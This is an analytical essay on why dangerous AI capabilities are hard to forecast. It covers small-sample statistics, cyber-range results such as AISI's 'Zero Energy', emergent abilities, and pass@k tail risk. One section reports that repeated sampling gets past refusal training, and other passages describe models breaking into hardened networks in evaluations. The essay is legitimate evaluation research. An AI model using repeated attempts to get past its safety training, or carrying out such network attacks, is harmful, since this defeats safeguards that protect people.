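The productivity figures are uncertain too. Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about 12 times from internal models, according to Cotra. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, tried several standard economic models on a similar figure and found that all implied an uplift above 2 times from coding agents alone, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In a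 survey that separates gains in speed from gains in value, METR (2026) points out that people may also use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. Such tasks raise the amount of code and the apparent speed-up by more than they raise the value of the work.

### Feedback and organisation

AI research has a further complication that the biology and cyber examples lack: progress towards the threshold can speed up later progress. Let v be the pace as a multiple of the old one, starting at 1, and suppose that each old-style year's worth of progress multiplies v by *m*. After *t* years the pace is

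v = 1/(1 − t × ln m)

and it reaches 2 after 0.5/ln m years. That takes 23 months if *m* is 1.3, 15 months if it is 1.5 and 9 months if it is 2. The next doubling takes half as long. Real progress would probably be slower than this because ideas get harder to find, but the example shows why early data are a poor guide. After six months, the pace is 1.15 if *m* is 1.3 and 1.25 if *m* is 1.5. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on a year of unusually good data, is 13 times as wide as that difference, yet the two cases reach double speed eight months apart.

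The pace of research also depends on company decisions that no model test covers. A company can speed up research by giving agents more computing power for experiments, or by letting them start new work without approval. Anthropic's replacement threshold also depends on cost, since it applies only if models could do the work for no more than about five times what its staff cost. A model that could do every job at six times the cost of staff would cross that threshold after a modest fall in the price of computing, even if it became no more capable.

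Tests of one agent at a time also omit how agents in an organisation behave together. In 2026, large groups of agents showed joint behaviour that such tests had not covered. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes one example, the use of a shared message board. Better tests of individual agents would not fill this gap, and METR finds even those increasingly difficult to provide. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

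## What a handful of test items can show

The tests closest to real hazardous work are also the smallest. Active Site's laboratory trial had five tasks, and AISI's published results up to the summer of 2026 came from two cyber ranges. The structural argument's second premise is that tests this small give a forecaster too little information. Ordinary statistics can show how little they give, which depends on whether the evaluator has too few runs or too few items.

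### Ten runs at one task

If a model has a fixed chance *p* of success at a task, the probability that it fails ten independent runs in a row is (1 − p)^10. This drops to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so after ten failures an evaluator can rule out only success rates above 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

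The table gives exact 95% intervals for several results, along with the intervals from the formula most people learn first, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and *n* is the number of runs. The exact intervals in the first and last rows are one-sided.

| Successes | Exact interval for the true rate | Interval from the common formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% | 0% to 0% |
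| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 2% to 58% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 30% to 90% |
| 12 of 12 | 78% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

The common formula fails badly at the extremes, where it implies that ten failures in ten attempts prove a task impossible. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged AI researchers to use the theorem to report standard errors, when many reported none. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) then warned against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, because the intervals are too narrow. They recommend alternatives such as Bayesian intervals. For three successes in ten, a Bayesian interval that initially treats every success rate as equally likely runs from 11% to 61%, which is still very wide.

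One checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, and the other in six of ten. If both had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The apparent doubling is therefore weak evidence of progress, and a forecaster should not extrapolate from it.

### More runs or more networks

All of these intervals concern the model's success rate on one task. A developer usually wants to know about the many networks that an attacker might choose. If an evaluator picks *k* networks at random and runs the model *m* times on each, the variance of the average success rate is

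σ²_items/k + σ²_runs/(k·m)

Here σ²_items measures how much the true success rate differs between networks, and σ²_runs measures how much results vary between runs on the same network. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of all networks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its true average success rate is 50%, σ²_items is 0.16 and σ²_runs is 0.09. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is as follows.

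| Networks | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 41 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 16 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 13 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5 points |

An evaluator learns far less about other networks from a thousand runs on one network than from one run on each of ten. Real data probably resemble this example, since Zhao found that METR's repeated runs of a task usually all succeeded or all failed. The formula also assumes the evaluator picks networks at random. In practice, a few designers build them, and networks from the same designers may share weaknesses that other networks lack.

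Irregular's suite has ten long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of them, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. As an estimate for other scenarios of the same kind, Astra's average score of 59% has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, however many times Irregular repeated each scenario. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable than that standard error suggests, because both models faced the same ten scenarios and an unusually easy or hard one would have affected both scores.

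### Floors and ceilings

A small test also reveals little about a model's ability when every run fails or every run succeeds. In the item model from earlier, the chance of success, *p*, depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty *b*. With *m* runs, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(m·p(1 − p)). The error is smallest, and the item most informative, when the model has an even chance of success. Ten runs give an error of 0.6 units if the model succeeds half the time, but 3.2 units if it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time.

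The next table follows five successive models, each two units more able than the last, on one hard item.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success per run | Chance that all ten runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% | 99.7% |
| −6 | 0.2% | 98% |
| −4 | 2% | 83% |
| −2 | 12% | 28% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |

The most likely record is zero successes for each of the first three models, then one, then five. Ability rises steadily throughout, but a forecaster who has seen only the three zeros has no slope to extrapolate and cannot tell whether success is two models away or ten. The same problem that occurs at this floor also occurs at a ceiling, where a model that always succeeds could be slightly or vastly better than the task requires.

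### "Zero Energy"

Results on the hardest cyber range built by the AI Security Institute (AISI) went from the bottom of the scale to the top between one OpenAI model and the next. AISI built a series of harder ranges after Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in April (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately included a vulnerable route in its earlier ranges for models to find, but didn't include one in Zero Energy.

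*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network's defences: separate account systems for the corporate, management and research departments, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and protective software on its machines. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login. Its only instruction is to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research department's main administrator account.

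GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

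By the 95% standard, 11 successes in 11 runs imply a true rate of at least 76%. If Sol had a dozen runs, its rate was at most 22%. In the item model, going from 22% to 76% takes an increase in ability of about 2.4 units, which would have raised the average on the earlier 1,000-item benchmark by only 12 points. The 2.4 units are a minimum, and the true gap could be several times as large, because the results set no upper limit on Astra's ability and no lower limit on Sol's.

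AISI first used the range when a model that could solve it already existed, so forecasters had no chance to see its pass rate rise gradually. They also couldn't have worked out from "The Last Ones" when a model would solve Zero Energy. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI considers the new range significantly harder but cannot say by how much. This is the uncertainty about the level L from the start of the argument. It was present even though the criterion for success was completely mechanical, so loose wording can't be the whole explanation for surprises like this one.

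Sol's failed runs could still have warned evaluators if some of them came close to succeeding. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no intended route whose steps evaluators can count, so someone has to judge which discoveries count as progress. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If that is right, Sol was close to solving the range even though its pass rate was zero.

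Other tests gave a clearer hint. Irregular had already reported that Sol found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. AISI says the Astra models solved Zero Energy partly by doing original security research, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Someone who knew about Sol's discoveries could reasonably have expected a model to do such research inside a network before long, but could not have predicted when from those discoveries alone.

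### What the setup error changes

AISI rightly switched off the models' safeguards to measure their ability, so the results do not describe the public versions. The range had automated protection but no people or AI systems watching for intruders and responding. Zorz notes that AISI also had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through, so it is unclear whether its size made the task easier.

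The setup error matters more for the statistics. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says the models effectively started from assumed compromise, as if they already had a foothold in the network.

This error is in the test item itself, so averaging over the 23 successful runs does not remove it. If the outer defences had worked as intended and stopped the models half the time, the expected number of successes would have been about 12. The error may also explain part of the surprise, because the range the models solved was easier than the one AISI had designed. It does not explain why Sol failed and Astra succeeded, if both had the same advantage. In the next version, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one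 outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

Even with these faults, one network is enough to support some conclusions. One convincing example is strong evidence that a model meets the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that concerns new end-to-end attacks, and AISI says its results support the Critical rating. One network is much weaker evidence for the part about "many" hardened systems. A small test can therefore help a developer recognise that a model has already crossed a threshold, but it gives almost no help in predicting the crossing.

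### OpenAI's rebuilt exploit test

OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench uses only flaws from June to August 2026. It addresses a ceiling on scores as well as contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the scores on both versions.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Original ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The new version has room above Astra's score, so it can show further progress. The reason both models did so much worse on it is less clear. Familiarity with the old flaws may have inflated the original scores. The new flaws may also be harder. OpenAI warns that some may not allow a complete exploit under the test's rules, so the highest achievable score could be below 100%. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need old and new flaws of equal difficulty.

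According to OpenAI, Sol's 5.5% also resulted from a cap of 300 turns, which a real customer would not face. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times the first figure but only 3.4 times the second, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the published pair of scores would have overestimated the jump from Sol to Astra.

All 20 items are flaws in one program, Chrome's V8 engine. Even if they behaved like a random sample of V8 flaws, Astra's 39% would have a standard error of up to 11 points. The uncertainty is greater for flaws in other programs, because skill with V8 may help on all 20 items and on little else. Miller found that standard errors on popular benchmarks could more than triple when the calculation accounted for groups of related questions.

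OpenAI also evaluated Astra on a second new benchmark, SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out a program's logic without its source code. Astra solved 88% of the tasks in a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. The test was already close to its ceiling when OpenAI first reported results for it.

### What more money would buy

Small tests are partly a matter of budget. Companies that spend billions of dollars on models could surely pay for more than one hardened network, and more money could quickly improve testing in some areas.

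Runs are already cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's cost $429. If a model has a 2% chance of success per run, an evaluator would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, which would cost roughly $25,000 at the lower price. Those runs could reveal progress that ten runs would probably miss. They would not help if the model lacked a necessary technique and failed the same way every time, and they would reveal little about performance on other networks.

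More networks would help with that, but they take much longer to produce. Suppose a new model can break into 20% of hardened networks and its predecessor into 5%. An evaluator would need about 50 networks for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even if each gave a clear yes or no and the new model broke into every network the old one had. Producing them at five months each would take one team about 21 years, or 21 teams one year.

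A government could afford that, although AISI needed outside specialists for a single range. It built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* also advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, but these may not be hard enough to be useful. Even a hundred networks would be uninformative if every model could already break into all of them, or if no model could break into any.

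Irregular has gone furthest towards solving this problem. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's experts group the challenges by predicted difficulty. Irregular ran both models on the same version of the suite.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
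| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% | 38% |

With this many challenges, the two overall scores have standard errors of two or three points, so the improvement is clearly real. FrontierCyber is therefore a counterexample to the claim that evaluators always measure dangerous capabilities with few items. That precision applies only to challenges like those in the suite. If the results on each pair of challenges had a correlation of 0.1, the 226 challenges would provide about as much information about unfamiliar kinds of attack as ten independent ones.

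A bank with reliable difficulty levels could also give early warning, because models would solve the easier challenges before the harder ones. The FrontierCyber results don't show that pattern. Sol did about equally well on the three lower levels, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The experts' predictions evidently didn't match how hard the challenges were for these models, so success on the Hard level is a poor guide to when a model will solve its first Elite challenge.

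Astra, the model that OpenAI rated Critical, still scored zero at the Elite level. Irregular concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but experts in OpenAI's own assessment got Astra to exploit a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two evaluations used different targets and probably differed in how much help the model had. Someone who saw only Irregular's results would have thought the threshold was still some way off. At this level of difficulty, the choice of items can determine whether a model appears to have reached the threshold, even when the test has many other items.

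Large banks are also hard to maintain. If an evaluator publishes the items, later models may learn the answers in training. If it keeps them secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or correctly graded. Items based on real software also change over time, because OpenAI and Irregular report the flaws that models discover and the software's maintainers fix them. As a result, a developer's scores from different years may not come from the same test.

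Evaluators can reduce this last problem by running older models on every new set of items, as OpenAI did with Sol on the recent V8 flaws. This compares old and new models on the same items, and a series of these comparisons can connect one test to the next. The method works only if the old model solves some of the new items and the new model does not solve them all. It would have worked for the rebuilt ExploitBench but not for Zero Energy.

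## What pass-or-fail scoring does to a trend

A run on Zero Energy counted as a success only if the model recovered one particular password, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have made almost no progress in its failed runs or come close to succeeding. The structural argument's third premise is that pass-or-fail scoring hides the progress a forecaster needs to see. Researchers have disputed a similar claim since 2022, mostly using arithmetic and exam questions rather than attacks.

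### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against model size, performance stays near chance and then climbs steeply, so extending the earlier points would not predict the climb. The paper lists dozens of examples, including a set of simple arithmetic problems on which OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

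In one case, a flat trend misled experts. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six of the tasks they also measured the loss, and it improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. They still thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose an option, and the loss did not show when accuracy would start to rise.

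In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) derived testable predictions from the objection that pass-or-fail scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, and the grader requires all five, the pass rate is p⁵. When *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the pass rate rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, while the average number of correct digits rises from 2.5 to 4 to 4.75. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct. Under this score, the models improved gradually with size. With a larger set of problems, even the small models solved a few.

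They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, two scores that give no partial credit. That share would mean less if most BIG-Bench results used those two scores anyway. More convincingly, LaMDA's jumps on several tasks disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. They also created a jump on purpose, using small image-copying networks whose error fell smoothly with size. The networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when a copied image counted as a success only if its error was below a chosen cutoff.

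Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models can never have them. Berti and colleagues doubt that the replacement score measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is one token away from the correct answer but 7,000 too low.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

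Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained under a smooth score, which suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of tasks. On eight sets, scores rose from the start. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2. The turning point remained when Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exams with two smooth measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score.

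The models' progress started suddenly, but their scores climbed gradually after that point. A forecaster with only earlier data would still have had no warning that the rise was coming.

The Brier score did improve before the turning point, but that improvement was misleading, because a model can improve its Brier score without answering any more questions correctly. Lower scores are better. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it 100% averages 1.5. If it instead gives each option 25%, it scores (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, which halves its score even though it still does no better than chance.

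Chance in training can also produce real jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. The two groups were still distinct when measured with a continuous score based on the loss for the worst digit.

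Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in the language model Qwen2.5. They randomly reset its upper layers, retrained it 80 times on the same mixture of news text and exam questions, and tested it on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge. Some of the 0.5-billion-parameter copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached or exceeded chance. All the 1.5-billion-parameter copies scored around chance or better. This is weak evidence about hazardous abilities, because failing to learn a format is very different from failing to learn an attack. But if leading models behave the same way, a smooth curve would give only the chance that a new model has the ability. Training a leading model costs too much to repeat dozens of times, so its developer would see only one of the possible outcomes.

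Even the loss can stay nearly flat and then drop. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on ten tasks, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute and then fell quickly. Before the fall, the models had already learned useful intermediate quantities, such as the carry in an addition. Removing the carry from a model that had mastered 16-bit addition raised its loss from less than a billionth to 0.03. Grading the models' answers more finely would not have revealed this early progress.

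Sun and Wang, however, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, according to Berti and colleagues. But each benchmark averages many items and the models come from many different families, so the results would probably look smooth even if single abilities jumped. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The scoring explanation works well for arithmetic, where the grader requires several digits to be correct at once, but the later experiments rule it out as a general explanation.

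### From log-probability to accuracy

A model's loss follows scaling laws, but its test scores often do not. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced step by step where predictability is lost between the two on multiple-choice questions. They used five families of openly available models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve well-known benchmarks. For each question and each family, they calculated how closely the score followed training compute, then counted the questions with a correlation above 0.75. The figures below are for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and the other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

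1. **The log-probability of the right answer.** A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, including the right answer. The logarithm of that probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions.
2. **The probability itself.** Undoing the logarithm changes the size of the gaps between models but not their order, so a correlation based on rank stays at the same value.
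3. **The share among the offered choices.** The grader ignores everything except the listed options and divides the probability of the right one by the total for all of them. Only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75.
4. **Accuracy.** The model gets 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise. This weakened the correlations further.

Most of the loss of predictability on ARC Challenge happens at the third step, which is continuous, before pass-or-fail scoring comes in at the fourth. The third step makes scores harder to predict because it takes into account the probabilities of the wrong answers. As models improve, they learn which answers are plausible, so the probabilities of the right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but not at the same rate. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that, for a given probability of the right answer, the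 probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

The table shows the effect with invented numbers for four successive models on one question. The probability of the right answer rises steadily, doubling with each model. One wrong answer becomes more likely in the second and third models, then less likely in the fourth.

| Model | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two together | Share of right answer | Brier score | Accuracy |
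|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.34 | 1 |
| B | 2% | 3% | 1% | 33% | 0.71 | 0 |
| C | 4% | 9% | 1% | 29% | 0.93 | 0 |
| D | 8% | 6% | 2% | 50% | 0.40 | 1 |

Models B and C would seem to have got worse if judged by accuracy alone. The Brier score gives the same impression because it uses the shares from the third step, which already reflect changes in the wrong answers. It replaces the abrupt fourth step with a gradual one but cannot recover the information lost in the third. In the data of Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, the Brier score correlated with compute better than accuracy did, but slightly less well than the share of the right answer.

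Averaging over many questions helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model gives the right answer a 40% probability on every question. If the three wrong answers get 20% each, the model answers every question correctly. If one wrong answer gets 50% on half of the questions, the model's accuracy drops to half, although the right answer still averages 40%. To derive accuracy from the loss, a forecaster needs to know how the probability is spread over the wrong answers to each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong answer, but they did not show that such trends would hold for larger models.

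Their correlation over existing models shows how regular the relationship is, but it doesn't show how well someone would have predicted the largest models' performance from that of the smaller ones, which they did not test.

### From exam questions to agents

The models in that analysis were small, had only learned to predict text, and chose answers from a list instead of writing their own. An agent attacking a network has no such list, so the figures of 90% and 40% don't measure its chances of success. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues leave open whether tests with free-form answers behave similarly.

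The mechanism probably does carry over, since an agent's success also depends on which mistakes it makes. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of picking the right command at one step of an attack. If the wrong commands only produce harmless error messages, it can try again and will usually get through. If they all lock the account, the attack ends there in 60% of runs. A forecaster who tracked only the probability of the right command would miss this difference, because that probability is the same in both cases.

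A second problem, specific to agents, is that an attack can succeed in many ways, whereas an exam question has one right answer. A model may give a tiny probability to the evaluator's solution and still break in another way. The probability given to the right answer, which followed compute best in the multiple-choice data, therefore has no obvious equivalent for attacks.

### Is the hazard itself all-or-nothing?

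Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo treat the task and the score as separate choices, and think smooth scores are probably better for forecasting. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". On this view, evaluators alarmed by a sudden threshold crossing should look at how they grade.

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that for many tasks people care about the strict score. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it could predict the strict score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Developers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but they could not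 predict other abilities even from a model with half its compute.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach can use the trend in jump height to predict when the athlete will succeed, but only if the coach knows how high the hurdle is.

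So a smooth score removes the surprise only if people also know which score corresponds to success. They do in arithmetic, where a forecaster can use the accuracy per digit to calculate roughly when models will start to get five-digit answers right, so the first side has the better argument in that case. The same calculation failed for "The Last Ones" because the average number of completed steps overstated how often models finished.

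For a single exploit, the division between success and failure exists outside the test. Code that almost escapes a browser's sandbox gives the attacker no control of the machine. But the success rate over many attempts can still rise gradually. If an attacker can make a thousand attempts, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% means about 20 successes instead of 10, so the total harm can grow gradually even though each attempt either works or fails. An evaluator who chooses to run a task once and record a fail loses the information about the success rate.

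A model that finds a serious flaw but cannot exploit it also fails the test, even though a skilled human could finish the work. Whether this partial result counts depends on the policy. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attacks requires success without human intervention, so an unfinished exploit does not meet it. Its High threshold for biology concerns help to novices, which can vary in degree. Some of the discreteness therefore comes from where a company sets its threshold, rather than from the metric or the hazard.

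In the laboratory trial at Active Site, participants with AI did better on almost every step but no better on the full set of core tasks. A larger trial might have found an increase on the full set too, but nobody could have calculated it from the step results alone, because the relation between the smooth score and success was unknown.

The threshold for AI research isn't based on a pass-or-fail test, so strict scoring can't explain why forecasters a year earlier underestimated the acceleration.

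The third premise is true of many tests but explains only part of the surprise. Pass-or-fail scoring hides early improvement, which evaluators can often detect with more runs or a finer score. Not knowing how that finer score relates to success is the larger problem and is harder to solve.

Forecasting may stay hard because, according to Barak, people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. Zero Energy, which has no intended route, fits this description. After GPT-6 Astra succeeded, evaluators could work out which discoveries had mattered and rescore Sol's failed runs. That would help them forecast results on the next network only if breaking into it required similar discoveries.

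## Why the best attempt matters more than the typical one

A success rate of 0.1% looks like failure on a benchmark, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. The structural argument's fourth premise is that the hazard depends on the best performance, while most tests report typical performance. The same model with the same prompt succeeds on some runs and fails on others. Some prompts work much better than others, and some users have more skill, money or computing time. On any given date, the strongest model is well ahead of the average one. Each of these sources of variation has its own upper end, or tail, and evidence about one tail is a poor guide to the others.

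### Equal averages, different tails

Researchers measure the effect of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has probability p_i of solving item *i* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for that item

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of solving an item at least once in k attempts, averaged over all items. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving an item on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. The table compares three imaginary models with the same average score.

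| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 10% of the time | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| Solves half the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first and last rows are the extremes for pass@50. A forecaster who knows only that the average is 10% can't narrow the range between them.

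Real models show similar differences. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to small models that had been trained to refuse them. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Phi-4 to 1.0%. When each model answered every request 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Phi-4 to 27.1%. These figures measure how often safety training fails, not whether a model can carry out a hazardous task, but in both cases the chance of seeing a rare result at least once rises with the number of attempts.

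Training can improve a model's typical attempt while making the best of many attempts worse. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own successful solutions to capture-the-flag exercises. With longer training, the model solved more of the practice exercises on the first attempt but fewer when it had many attempts, because its solutions had become less varied.

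### How success grows with more attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of repeated attempts, used models that are now old. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

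If all the problems had been equally hard for the model, 30 attempts would have solved over 99% of them. But 250 attempts left 44% unsolved, so the model's chance of solving many of the problems on any one attempt must have been tiny or zero. Another model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If those problems had been equally hard for it, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86%. The Pythia models solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts.

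Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of the share of problems solved often followed a power law in the number of attempts. This was puzzling because, for a single problem with success probability p per attempt, the chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the mix of problem difficulties. Easy problems are solved quickly, so the remaining problems are increasingly hard and the average improves more slowly.

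Suppose the success rates on a benchmark's items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of items still unsolved after *k* attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). That leaves 9% unsolved after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. An item with a 50% success rate would have a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). The exponent *b* therefore depends only on the hardest items. One model they examined, Llama 3 8B, departed from the power law because every harmful prompt in the data eventually got past its safety training, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the rise in the share that succeeded.

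*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) estimates the exponent b at 0.12 for the SWE-bench Lite data and 0.34 for a different model on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is about eight times as many on HumanEval and more than 300 times as many on SWE-bench Lite. An attacker facing tasks like those in SWE-bench Lite would soon gain little from extra attempts.

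### Predicting many attempts from a few

Evaluators can rarely run thousands of attempts at every item, so they want to predict pass@k from a small sample. A common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the scores and extends it. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that this method often predicted impossible success rates above 100%, and they proposed a three-step method of their own.

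1. They run the model a limited number of times, choosing at each step the item with the fewest successes so far. Most of the budget therefore goes to the hard items, which determine pass@k when *k* is large.
2. They assume that the success rates across items follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, and choose the parameters that make the observed successes and failures most likely.
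3. They average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve.

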